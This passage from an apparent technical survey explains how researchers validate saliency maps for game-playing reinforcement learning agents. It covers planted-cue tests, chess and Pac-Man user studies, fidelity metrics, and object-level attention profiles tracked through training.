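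Examples can also lead to a discovery that others can verify. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps of Ms. Pac-Man agents that played badly and found that the agents tracked neither the ghosts nor Pac-Man. This led them to check the rewards, which didn't penalise an agent when a ghost caught it. They didn't retrain the agents with a penalty, so it's still a guess that the missing penalty caused the bad play. An older method might have led to the same discovery.

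### A cue planted in the agent

A saliency map is easier to judge if the experimenter already knows what the agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues tried to arrange this by adding "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, whose brightness encoded a strong expert agent's most probable action. They then trained new agents to copy the expert. These agents, which the group called overfit, could ignore the game and use only the hints to choose an action. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels had random values.

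The group stopped training after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines. Nobody in the group could tell the overfit agents from the others by watching them play. The blur maps showed a clear difference in all three games, with the overfit agents' saliency on the hint pixels.

The control agents are the best part of this design because both kinds of agent had extra pixels in the same place, so a method that marks anything bright or high in contrast would have marked them for both. But the test was easy, because the cue never moved, stood apart from the rest of the scene and contained the whole answer. The blur map passed it even though, as Huber's group later found, the map hardly depends on the weights of the output layer.

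The group also assumed that the overfit agents used the hints. It could have checked this by scrambling the hints during play and measuring how far the return fell. The group reported only its own method's maps of these agents, so the experiment doesn't show that blurring is better than taking gradients.

### What the students learned from the maps

The same group surveyed 31 students, who watched videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, answered questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy. The head counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

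| Answer | Plain video | Video with map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% (11 students) | 58.1% (18) |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

Seven more students chose the control agent when the saliency map was added, but the map was not the only thing that changed. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so by the second round they had watched each agent twice, and being asked the same question again may have suggested that their first answer was wrong. A second group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much of the change came from repetition. A significance test would also need the number of students who switched in each direction, which the totals don't show.

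The students' comments do suggest that the maps had an effect, since many said they switched after seeing that the overfit agent attended to "the green dots". When asked what that agent mainly used to decide, 67.7% of them named the ball after the plain video, and 67.7% named the hint pixels after the video with maps.

This second result mostly shows that people can read a saliency map. If the map had wrongly marked the hint pixels for the control agent, the students would probably have believed that too. To test whether viewers can tell a good map from a bad one, the survey would have needed a group that saw false maps.

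### Agreement with chess experts

For chess, Puri and colleagues used human judgement as the standard. They collected 100 puzzles, each with one correct move, and asked three experts to mark the pieces that were important for playing it. The experts were rated above 2200 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. A piece counted as important if at least two of them marked it.

The group then compared each method's scores with the experts' marks, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen marked piece has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. SARFA reached 0.92, more than both older methods. The area was still 0.92 after the group removed a random piece that the experts had left unmarked from each position, and also after it removed one that SARFA had scored as unimportant. The average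 agreement is therefore stable, though individual maps could still have changed.

SARFA combines its two parts with a harmonic mean. On the same 100 puzzles used to compare SARFA with older methods, the harmonic mean did better than either part alone and better than their arithmetic mean, geometric mean or minimum. If the group chose the harmonic mean because of this result, the comparison with older methods is slightly biased towards SARFA.

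An open line often makes a move work, but SARFA can't score empty squares because it only removes pieces, as Puri and colleagues acknowledge. This limit doesn't lower SARFA's score on the dataset, because the experts marked only pieces.

A saliency map can agree with experts without being faithful to the agent, because the experts marked what makes the move good rather than what made the agent choose it. In the Pong experiment by Delfosse's group, the agent depended on the opponent's paddle, but a human player would say to watch the ball. If experts had marked those frames, a faithful map would have scored badly for marking the opponent, while one that wrongly marked only the ball would have scored well.

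What experts consider important and what the agent relies on are likely to overlap more for Stockfish, the engine in the chess tests, because it searches ahead through possible moves, and a tactic stops working in that search if a vital piece is missing. But one reason to inspect an agent is to find out whether it relies on something no expert would think of, and a method selected for agreement with experts may be worse at showing this.

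### The chess players

Puri's group also tested whether the maps help people solve puzzles. Each player saw a puzzle either without a map or with a map from one of three methods. The players were rated 1600 to 2000, well below the experts who marked the pieces.

An early draft of *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes a study with 15 players and 10 puzzles. The final text and the project's website both give 40 players and 15 puzzles. The percentages are the share of puzzles solved.

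| Version | No map | SARFA | Greydanus's method | Q-drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 56.67% | 72.41% | 37.48% | 59.51% |
| Final | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |

The text describes the Q-drop maps as marginally better than no map. This matches the draft, but in the final table players with Q-drop maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without a map. The sentence was probably left over from the draft. The first two columns are also identical in both versions, which is odd because the number of players more than doubled. The group may have collected new answers only for the older methods.

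The paper's headline claim is that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and cuts solving time by 31% "over existing approaches". In the draft's table, players took 77.53 seconds on average without a map, 52.95 with SARFA, 60.23 with Greydanus's method and 59.75 with the Q-drop. SARFA therefore cuts the time by 32% compared with no map but only 11% to 12% compared with the older methods, so the 31% seems to use the wrong baseline. No difference between the accuracy figures in the final version is 25%, either in percentage points or as a proportion. The closest match is in the draft, where SARFA is 24 points above the average of the two older methods. It is better to cite the solving rates themselves and state which version they come from.

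The 16-point gain over no map is more convincing if it comes from more answers. If every player tried every puzzle once and the four conditions were equally common, the draft had about 38 answers per condition and the final version had 150. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about ±21 points in the draft and ±11 in the final version. Both margins are somewhat too narrow because each player gave several answers.

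A more basic problem with the task is that the map acts as a hint to the puzzle. The engine has already found the correct move, and the map shows which pieces matter for it. An arrow showing the move itself would help even more, but it wouldn't explain how the engine chose it. The study is good evidence that SARFA maps make better chess hints than the other maps did, but it doesn't show that the players understood the engine better. The low rates for the older methods suggest that a map pointing to the wrong pieces can be worse than none. But Puri's group used its own implementation of the Q-drop, and Greydanus's group designed its method for video games, so neither method's creators had adapted it to chess.

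### Can people predict what the agent will do?

A user who understands an agent should be able to predict its choices. Iyer and colleagues tested this with 40 participants and an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man. Participants first did an easier task, in which they watched a five-second clip and judged whether three object maps belonged to it. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

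The researchers also treated the participants as a single classifier, using the share who answered "match" as its score, and got an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. That figure is for the group's pooled answers, which can be much more accurate than a typical participant's.

For the prediction task, each clip stopped just before an important move. Half the participants then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw the object maps for the same frames. Participants predicted the move correctly 56.5% of the time with screenshots and 58.0% with maps, a difference that is not significant. However, the people with maps were at a disadvantage because the maps showed how each object affected the value but not clearly what the object was or where the walls were. A third group that saw both the screenshots and the maps would have shown whether the maps add anything to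 the screen.

The average doesn't show how much the results differed between clips. In one of the ten, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three-quarters of the screenshot group expected the agent to go for the cherry, as a person might, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down. The map group also did significantly better on a second clip, but the screenshot group did significantly better on a third. Maps may be most useful when the agent doesn't do what a human player would, but the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards. Testing it would require choosing such clips in advance.

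Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used an image classifier and a stricter design. Their 64 participants had to predict whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples and the network's answers. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, so the map couldn't reveal the answer as it could in the chess study.

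Participants who saw maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct answer per 14 questions, and their confidence was no higher. Across all participants, accuracy was 79.4% when the network correctly recognised the animal, but only 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed one that was. People expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9% of the chosen photographs. The researchers point out that the design didn't allow a proper comparison between the three kinds of outcome, but the figures give little support to the idea that maps help people foresee a network's mistakes.

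The maps had a much larger effect on what people talked about. With maps, 83.9% of the features participants named as important to the network were ones a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% without maps. The rest were general properties such as lighting or image quality, which may also affect the network but can't appear as a bright patch. A map can therefore give people a much more definite account of the network without making them much better at predicting its output.

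Prediction can also be automated. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines functions that mimic an agent's behaviour and adapts attribution methods to explain behaviour instead of a single output. An experimenter can score a mimic by how often it picks the agent's action in new situations, without recruiting human participants. A high score would not show that the mimic uses the same features as the agent.

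### Methods trained to score well

Fidelity scores don't depend on human opinion, but researchers can design a method to do well on them. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to produce maps that score well on ten fidelity metrics. Four of the metrics test whether, across many different sets of inputs, hiding a set with a larger total saliency changes the model's output more. The other six, which include insertion and deletion, depend only on how the saliency scores rank the inputs.

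The training examples come from existing saliency methods. For each input, the group runs several methods, discards maps that are nearly the same, and scores the rest on all ten metrics. It keeps only the maps that reach a threshold on every metric. The explainer learns to imitate these maps while also minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \tau\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in I}\phi(x)_i\Bigr)_{I},\ \bigl(\Delta_x(I)\bigr)_{I}\Bigr]$$

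*D* is the set of training inputs, φ(*x*)ᵢ is the explainer's score for part *i* of input *x*, and *I* is a set of parts. Δₓ(*I*) is the change in the model's output when those parts are hidden, and τ is a correlation over many such sets. The loss is low when the total score of a set correlates strongly with the effect of hiding it.

Guo and colleagues tested the explainer on 12 tasks with images, text and tables, and report the highest overall fidelity across the ten metrics. But they had used the same metrics to select the training examples, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked. The ten metrics also overlap a good deal, because several of the formulas differ only in which sets of inputs they hide. A test on a metric not used in training, or on a planted cue, would be more informative.

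The group argues that its objective can be used in place of the missing ground truth. The proof assumes that one set of scores gives the best possible correlation for every choice of hidden sets. Such scores would also be best on the other metrics, but for some models they can't exist.

Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man agent retreats if it sees either of two ghosts. Hiding a pellet changes the Q-value by 2, hiding one ghost changes nothing, and hiding both ghosts changes it by 3. Hiding the pellet has more effect than hiding ghost 1, so the pellet must have the higher score. But hiding the pellet and ghost 2 together changes the Q-value by 2, which is less than hiding both ghosts does. Ghost 2 adds the same amount to each pair's total score, so ghost 1 must have a higher score than the pellet, which contradicts the first requirement. The explainer can still learn a useful compromise for this agent,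 but there are no ideal scores for it to approach.

Once trained, the explainer produces a map in a single pass without querying the model. This is fast, but randomising the model's weights would not change the explainer's maps. The parameter-randomisation check is therefore meaningful only after retraining the explainer for the randomised model. For the same reason, an explainer for an agent that is still learning would gradually go out of date.

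### What a convincing validation contains

- A statement of what the method is better at, and examples chosen by a rule that the researchers fixed before they saw the maps.
- A planted cue that at least one existing method misses, control agents for which the cue is useless, and a test of behaviour confirming that the other agents depend on it.
- A parameter-randomisation check, and fidelity scores that the researchers did not use to design or tune the method, with more than one way of hiding inputs.
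- Older methods whose settings the researchers tuned as carefully as their own.
- If the claim is about understanding, a study in which people predict the agent's choices in new situations, including its mistakes, with separate groups that see no map and a false map.
- The number of answers in each condition and the margin of error, so that readers can work out the headline figure for themselves.

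## How to measure saliency over many situations and through training

Even a faithful saliency map describes only one frame, and the choice of frame can influence what the map suggests. A measurement must use the same frames for every agent, give a number for each object, and be repeatable throughout training. Beylier and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) meet these requirements with an attention profile, which is the share of saliency that falls on each named object, averaged over many inputs. "Attention" here means only this share, and the agents they studied have no attention layers.

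### From maps to an attention profile

The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the objects and label their pixels. For Breakout, these are the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the displayed score. A program reads the positions of moving objects from the console's memory.
2. Collect a fixed set of 50 inputs in which every object is visible and none overlap. The group took three inputs from each of ten trained and ten untrained A2C agents, then kept 50 of the 60.
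3. For each input, use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to pass relevance from the outputs back to the last hidden layer. Keep the neurons that together hold 90% of it.
4. From each of these neurons, pass relevance back to the pixels and add it up within each object.
5. Multiply each neuron's sums by the neuron's own relevance, add the results and average over the inputs.
6. Repeat with the same inputs at regular points in training, and with other saliency methods.

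Steps 3 to 5 give object *j* the score

$$h(o_j) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\,R_j^{(k)}(x)$$

where *X* is the set of inputs and *S* the set of neurons kept. *Rₖ* is the relevance of neuron *k*, and *Rⱼ*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the part of that neuron's map that lies on the object.

Suppose two neurons have relevances of 6 and 4. The first neuron's map puts 0.5 on the ball and 0.2 on the bricks, and the second puts 0.1 on the ball and 0.6 on the bricks. The ball scores 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the bricks score 6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.6. With no other objects, the bricks have 51% of the attention.

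That figure depends on summing relevance over pixels. If the ball covers 10 pixels and the bricks cover 1,000, the ball has about 94 times as much relevance per pixel. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) used an earlier version of the method, which averaged relevance per pixel and used 150 frames. Both versions are valid, but a large share for a large object means little unless compared with another agent's share on the same frames.

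Fixed inputs make that comparison possible. The edges and colours in the frames also stay the same throughout training, so a change in the profile must come from the network's weights.

The other saliency methods (gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring) are weaker checks than they seem. The group used them to measure effects on the last hidden layer instead of the outputs, so replacing the output layer's weights with random ones would not change these profiles. In the group's own Pong games, all three methods also put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, which the usual profile leaves out.

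### The bricks in Breakout

The first of the group's three studies compared four training algorithms on four Atari games, with ten agents for each combination. A2C and PPO train a policy directly. DQN and QR-DQN learn action values and train repeatedly on stored past play, called a replay buffer. QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns.

In Breakout, the attention of all four agents moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle before their results noticeably improved. The DQN and QR-DQN agents later shifted their attention back to the bricks.

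To test whether this affected behaviour, the group recoloured the bricks and measured the change in reward as a fraction of the original reward. A value of −1 means the agent earned no reward with the recoloured bricks.

| Algorithm | Attention on the bricks | Final score | Change in reward with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, PPO | about 20% | about 400 | about 0 |
| QR-DQN | about 60% | about 400 | close to −1 |
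| DQN | about 60% | about 200 | close to −1 |

As a control, the group recoloured the displayed score and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This change had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms. The QR-DQN agents are the most instructive because they scored about as well as the A2C and PPO agents, so their weakness could not be detected from their scores.

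Recolouring the bricks is an intervention, so it shows that the DQN and QR-DQN agents' play depends on how the bricks look, but it doesn't show what the agents use the bricks for. The agents receive greyscale images, so they see a new colour only as a change in brightness. Trying several colours would show how general the weakness is.

The evidence that attention predicts the weakness is more limited, because it comes from four algorithms in two families that differ in many ways, including their outputs. A Q-value includes the state value, and the remaining bricks help to predict future points. A network that outputs Q-values may therefore respond to the bricks more than one that outputs a policy, regardless of what the agent uses to choose its moves.

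The group tested another difference, the replay buffer, by training DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers of 100 to one million steps. Larger buffers raised attention on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. This is better evidence than the comparison between families, because one training setting changed both the profile and the behaviour. But there were only three agents per buffer size. A harder test would compare many DQN agents with identical settings to see whether those with the most attention on the bricks lose the most reward.

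### The tunnel over 200 epochs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, had already tracked DQN agents through training on Breakout. They saved each network after every epoch of 100,000 updates, for 200 epochs, and repeated the training six times. They then computed LRP maps for every saved network on the same recorded frames, 500 from early in a game and 500 from late. Their measure corrects for size:

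$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on object}}{\text{total relevance in frame}} \times \frac{\text{area of frame}}{\text{area of object}}$$

An object whose pixels have average relevance gets *r* = 1.

Relevance on the ball rose first, before the networks could play well, and relevance on the paddle rose a few epochs later. After 40 to 50 epochs, relevance on the tunnel region began to rise, and it levelled off around epoch 80. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret this as a shift to a tunnel-building strategy.

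They also varied the network and the replay memory. A network with one fully connected layer instead of two soon had high relevance on the ball and paddle but never on the tunnel, and it returned only three out of four balls. With a larger replay memory, relevance rose later and more abruptly on the tunnel and became more concentrated there. This fits Beylier's later finding that larger replay memories increase attention on the bricks.

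The tunnel result depends heavily on the saliency method. A tunnel is black, so the LRP rule used in the other layers would give it no relevance. In the lowest layer, the team therefore used a rule that distributes relevance by the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. When they repeated the measurement with gradient maps, the tunnel got no saliency in any of the six runs, so gradient maps alone would not have shown the shift.

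The team defined the tunnel as the cleared part of the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks, so its measure can't distinguish an agent that recognises tunnels from one that responds to a gap in the usual corner. The team watched the agents play but didn't test this by moving the tunnel.

### Two balls in Pong

In their second study, Beylier and colleagues changed the reward. They wrote three versions of Pong and trained A2C agents on each:

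- The baseline version has one ball and the usual scoring.
- The distractor version adds a second ball that brings no reward.
- In the dual version, the agent also gains a point each time it hits the second ball and loses one each time it misses.

With 50 agents per version, the profiles in the two-ball games separated almost completely. The group tested this with ANOSIM, which uses ranked distances between profiles. Its statistic *R* is 0 for no separation and 1 for complete separation. The result was *R* = 0.97 with p = 0.01, the lowest p-value possible with 99 random reshufflings. Agents in the distractor version had more attention on the first ball, and agents in the dual version had more on the second.

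To compare attention with behaviour, Beylier and colleagues tested 20 agents from each version of the game in 100 trials each. In these trials, described in the 2024 version of their paper, both balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, further apart than the paddle is long, so the agent can hit only one. The agents most often hit the ball they attended to most. Agents from the distractor version still sometimes went for the worthless ball, to which they also still paid some attention.

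This measures behaviour directly, but the reward could have produced both the attention and the choice, so the match between them doesn't show that one causes the other. A correlation between the two among agents trained on the same version would be more convincing than a difference between versions.

The versions also differ in how the second ball moves, as well as in reward. It passes through the opponent's paddle in the dual version and bounces off it in the distractor version. The opponent's program always places its paddle at the height of the first ball, so an agent could locate that ball from the paddle, as the Pong agents in Delfosse's experiment did. The first ball's own share would then understate how much the agent relies on the ball's position.

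The paper doesn't report a behavioural control for ball colour. Its main text says that swapping the balls' colours did not alter the agents' preferences. The appendix it refers to shows that agents newly trained with swapped colours kept the same attention pattern, but it doesn't report which ball they hit.

### Moving the buttons

The third study used PPO agents that control a simulated arm with 26 muscles. A screen shows a colour, and the agent has to press the matching one of four buttons. Its inputs include vision and proprioception (information about the arm's own joints and muscles). Proprioception received more attention than vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had learned where the buttons were and no longer needed to look at them.

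The researchers trained new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. After 50 million steps, these agents had more attention on the buttons than agents trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009). They also scored lower on average (−4.5 compared with 76.4), and the researchers attribute the lower score to the harder task.

The paper calls the test a paired t-test, but the two groups of agents trained separately, and the published figures suggest that "paired" is a mistake. With ten agents per group and the reported effect size of 1.31, an unpaired test gives *t* = 1.31 × √5 ≈ 2.93 and p ≈ 0.009, as published, while a paired test would give a p of about 0.0025. It is less clear how many agents the training curves include, since the text says three per task and the figure's caption says ten. When the researchers repeated the comparison with gradient maps, attention on the buttons was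 again higher on average, but they describe the t-test as inconclusive, with p above 0.01.

The result fits the group's suspicion that the original agents had overfitted to fixed buttons, but it isn't a test of those agents. A more direct test would be to move the buttons in front of an agent trained with fixed ones and record where its hand goes. If the hand went to the old positions, that would confirm the suspicion without a saliency map. The low score also makes the extra attention hard to interpret, because a network can respond strongly to the buttons without having learned to press them.

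### What the labels and frames leave out

An attention profile can only include objects that someone has labelled. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that relations such as distance and speed are harder to label, though an agent may depend on them. Because the objects must not overlap, the profile also excludes some important moments, such as when the ball is among the bricks.

Fifty inputs are few for a game with thousands of decisions. In the group's tests, the number of inputs affected the shares, but the pattern stayed similar even with small sets. The final Breakout profiles also stayed much the same when freshly collected frames replaced the fixed set. A stable average can still hide differences between situations, and 50 frames are too few to split by, say, whether the ball is near the paddle or far away.

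Object size is harder to deal with. When the group doubled the size of the ball in Pong, the ball's share of attention was much larger even before the network had learned anything. During training, attention on the paddles fell, which may be a real change of strategy. The group says it can't fully separate the effect of the ball's size on the measurement from a change in strategy.

If nobody knows which objects to name, one can group whole maps by similarity. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with spectral relevance analysis, which shrinks the maps to a common size and sorts them into clusters for a person to inspect. For an image classifier that recognised horses, the relevance in two of the four clusters was on a source tag, a line of text found on about a fifth of the horse photographs. This suggested editing the tag in pictures to test whether it caused the classification. When the team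 removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse".

### Human gaze as a reference

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared agents' maps with where people look, so they didn't have to name objects. They trained a network on recorded eye movements of skilled players in six Atari games to predict human gaze on frames from an agent's play. They made blur maps of PPO agents at ten points in training, using the same 100 frames per game each time.

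The average correlation between the agents' saliency maps and the predicted gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after. The gaze network's predictions correlated at only 0.56 with real gaze, so a correlation of 1 isn't a realistic target. In the five games where the agents learned to score, the correlation between similarity to human gaze and game score averaged 0.81.

That last figure does not by itself show that human-like attention improves play, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Guo and colleagues partly addressed this by also measuring how similar the agents' maps were to a simple map of motion on the screen. That similarity correlated with the score at only 0.40. In the sixth game, Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps also became more human-like, although the agents never scored a point.

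In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' saliency maps resembled human gaze more in the frames just before the agent lost a life than in ordinary frames. In one example, the map marked both Pac-Man and the ghost, but the agent still ran into the ghost. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps resembled human gaze less before a death, and in one frame the agent's map did not mark an enemy that the human map did. The team uses this contrast to separate failures of perception from failures of decision. That is a reasonable first guess, but a ghost can be salient even if the network has not computed where it is heading.

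The team also varied the discount factor γ and found that the maps were most human-like at γ = 0.9. In Breakout, saliency lay mainly on the ball at γ = 0.9, but on the number of lives left at γ = 0.9999. In Seaquest, agents trained at 0.9 scored 15% more than those trained at the usual 0.99. As with the replay buffer, changing γ changed both the maps and the play, so it remains unclear whether the change in what the agents relied on explains the change in score.

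### Why the Amidar and Breakout claims could still fail

In the Amidar experiment by Atrey's group, false scores reduced the agent's reward while saliency on the score stayed nearly the same. Beylier's results don't contradict this, because in both studies altering something with high saliency harmed the agent's play.

Atrey's group kept the agent fixed, changed the game and asked whether saliency would change with behaviour. Beylier's group kept the frames fixed, compared different agents and asked whether those with more attention on the bricks would lose more when the bricks changed. Both findings would hold even if a DQN agent could still have 60% of its attention on recoloured bricks while its reward collapsed. A gap between 20% and 60% across separately trained agents is also much easier to detect than a link between small changes in saliency and reward from one step to the next.

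The claims also differ in what they predict. "This agent relies on the bricks" predicts only that changing the bricks will affect its play, whereas "this agent aims at tunnels" also specifies which feature of the bricks matters and how the agent responds to it. The attention profile counts all the bricks as one object, so an agent with a large share of its attention on them could be responding to a tunnel, a gap in one corner or just the brightness of the wall.

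## How to find the reason when map and behaviour disagree

There are at least six reasons why an experiment can fail to support what a map suggested, and each needs a different fix. It makes sense to start with the causes that an experimenter can check on saved frames before moving to those that need new play.

### The map explains a value, but the claim is about an action

A feature that indicates how well the game is going can be bright on a saliency map of the state value or a Q-value without affecting the agent's next move. If the experimenter removes the feature and the agent plays as before, the map and the behaviour seem to disagree. They are compatible, because the map shows what affects the value estimate and the feature can change that estimate without changing which move the agent chooses.

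Two saliency maps can have opposite signs because they explain different quantities. Beechey and colleagues give an example from a small version of Mastermind, in which the agent has to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct, so the code must be AB or BA. It then guesses BA. The clue has a large positive score for this choice and for the expected return, but a large negative score for the predicted return, because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code.

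You can test for this cause by hiding the object in a saved frame and recording the state value and action probabilities before and after. If the value falls from 26 to 20 while the probability of moving left stays at 0.8, the object affects the value prediction but not the action. If the agent outputs only Q-values, you can subtract their average from each one, both before and after hiding the object, as Huber's group did.

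### The altered image is unlike anything in training

Atrey and colleagues warned that a network's response to an image the game would never produce may mean little. A grey patch may disturb the network wherever it is placed, which makes an irrelevant area look important. A light blur may cause the opposite error by leaving an important object recognisable, so that it looks irrelevant.

The usual sign that the patch itself is affecting the agent is a score that depends on how the experimenter hides the object, as the fidelity scores in Huber's benchmark did. The experimenter can check this by putting the same patch on an area that shouldn't matter, and by removing the object from the game's state and letting the game draw the frame. If covering the object changes the action but removing it doesn't, the patch probably caused the change.

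Agreement between several saliency methods can't replace these controls. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution methods with direct interventions on features inside a network. Where the methods agreed, they were no more likely to match the causal effects. The methods also detected an inserted sentiment signal but couldn't locate a deleted one.

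### Two inputs carry the same information

Suppose an agent acts if it sees either of two cues, A or B. Let the output *v* be 1 if it acts and 0 if it doesn't. When both cues are visible, hiding just one leaves the output at 1, because the agent still sees the other. Hiding both changes the output to 0. A map made by hiding one thing at a time is therefore blank, even though the cues completely determine what the agent does.

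Shapley values avoid this because they also count the cases in which the other cue is already hidden:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(A,B) - v(B)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

B also gets one half. But these scores don't reveal that either cue is enough, because an agent that needs both cues gets the same scores:

| The agent acts if it sees | Effect of hiding A | Effect of hiding B | Effect of hiding both | Shapley values of A and B |
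|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| A and B together | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| A (it ignores B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |

Here a hidden cue counts as absent. The alternative is to average over the situations in play that match the visible cues. If A and B always appear together, in half of all frames, this alternative gives each cue ¼ for all three agents, since they all act in the same frames. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two ways of handling hidden features agree only when the features are independent.

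You can test for this cause by hiding objects in pairs as well as singly. Ten objects make 45 pairs, which is manageable on saved frames. You can also make the cues conflict, as Delfosse's group did by freezing the opponent's paddle in Pong.

Redundant cues also make it hard to generalise from one agent to others trained in the same way. Suppose two training runs produce equally good Pong agents, one that relies on the ball and one that relies on the opponent's paddle. If a ranking of the inputs is the same for both agents, it is wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that with strongly correlated inputs, no ranking can be faithful to each agent, stable across training runs and complete, meaning that no pair of inputs is tied. One solution is to score the correlated inputs as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even for very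 simple functions with one correlated group, and that group scores can succeed.

### Memory holds what the current frame does not

Blurring only the current frame may make an object look irrelevant on the map even though a recurrent agent remembers it. Hiding the object for longer should then affect the agent's behaviour more, whereas an agent that ignores the object will be unaffected however long it is hidden. If the agent receives a stack of recent frames, the object has to be hidden in every frame of the stack.

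Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure the importance of memory directly. They shrank the agent's memory vector by 1% at each step and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, while in Space Invaders the pattern was less clear. They warned that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. One could check this by shrinking the signal from the current frame by the same proportion. If both effects peak together, the peak is little evidence that memory in particular matters more at that moment.

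Swapping memories is a more specific test. The experimenter saves two moments with nearly the same screen but different histories, then runs the network on the first screen with the memory from the second moment. If the agent takes the action it took at the second moment, the information behind that choice was in its memory.

### The behaviour measure is too coarse

Suppose hiding an object changes the agent's action in 1% of frames and has no effect in the rest. If its saliency score is 1 in the affected frames and 0 elsewhere, its average score is 0.01. If hiding a second object shifts the output by 0.1 in every frame but never changes the action, that object looks ten times as bright on the average map.

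Now suppose that each changed action is fatal. If the risk is the same in every frame, the chance of surviving 1,000 frames without seeing the first object is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. Half of all games would end within 69 frames. The average map is faint because the changes are rare, but the agent can't survive without the object.

A saliency map can also be bright when the return does not change. Hiding an object might change the action in half of all frames, while the agent corrects its course one frame later and gets the same return. The effect of a changed action on the return can also depend on the situation. In Beechey and colleagues' example of a car that follows road signs, turning the other way at the first junction does not lower the expected return. At the second, the expected return is 9 if the car follows the sign and 4 if it turns at random, because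 a wrong turn takes it off the map.

As long as the changes don't affect one another, the loss per frame is roughly

$$\text{loss} \approx P(\text{action changes}) \times \text{average cost of a change}$$

If a fatal change of action loses 100 points, the rare changes lose 0.01 × 100 = 1 point per frame on average, and the frequent harmless ones lose 0.5 × 0 = 0. To measure the loss from each change, you can save the game wherever hiding the object changes the action, then continue from that moment twice, once with the original action and once with the changed one. In both runs, the agent sees everything from the next frame on. The loss is the difference in return between the two runs.

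Averaging can also cancel out signed scores. An object that pushes the agent left in half of the frames and right in the other half may have an average score of zero. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* reports a related problem, in which scores for single inputs had an advantage in predicting the direction of an effect but lost it when averaged. It is worth plotting the scores for individual frames before trusting an average.

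Return can also be too coarse a measure. An agent that loses sight of one enemy may take a longer route and finish with the same score. Its path or its choice of actions would show the difference.

### The observer's story goes beyond the map

Several strategies can produce the same map and the same play, so a viewer who infers the strategy from them may pick the wrong one, even if the map is faithful. In Amidar, for example, displaying false scores made the agent play worse. This shows that the agent depends on the score display, but not that it uses the score to navigate.

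The map may correctly show that an object affects the agent's action, while the researcher's explanation of how it does so is wrong. This is likely when removing the object from the game changes the action, but the agent doesn't do what the explanation predicts in a new situation. The remedy is to write down at least two explanations that fit the map, then find a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

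### The paddle in Pong

Several of these causes could apply to the Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied. When they watched it without maps, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top, a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. The maps marked the agent's own paddle and not the approaching ball, so the researchers concluded instead that the agent carries out a precise series of actions and has overfitted to this predictable opponent. After the kill shot, the saliency was entirely around the ball.

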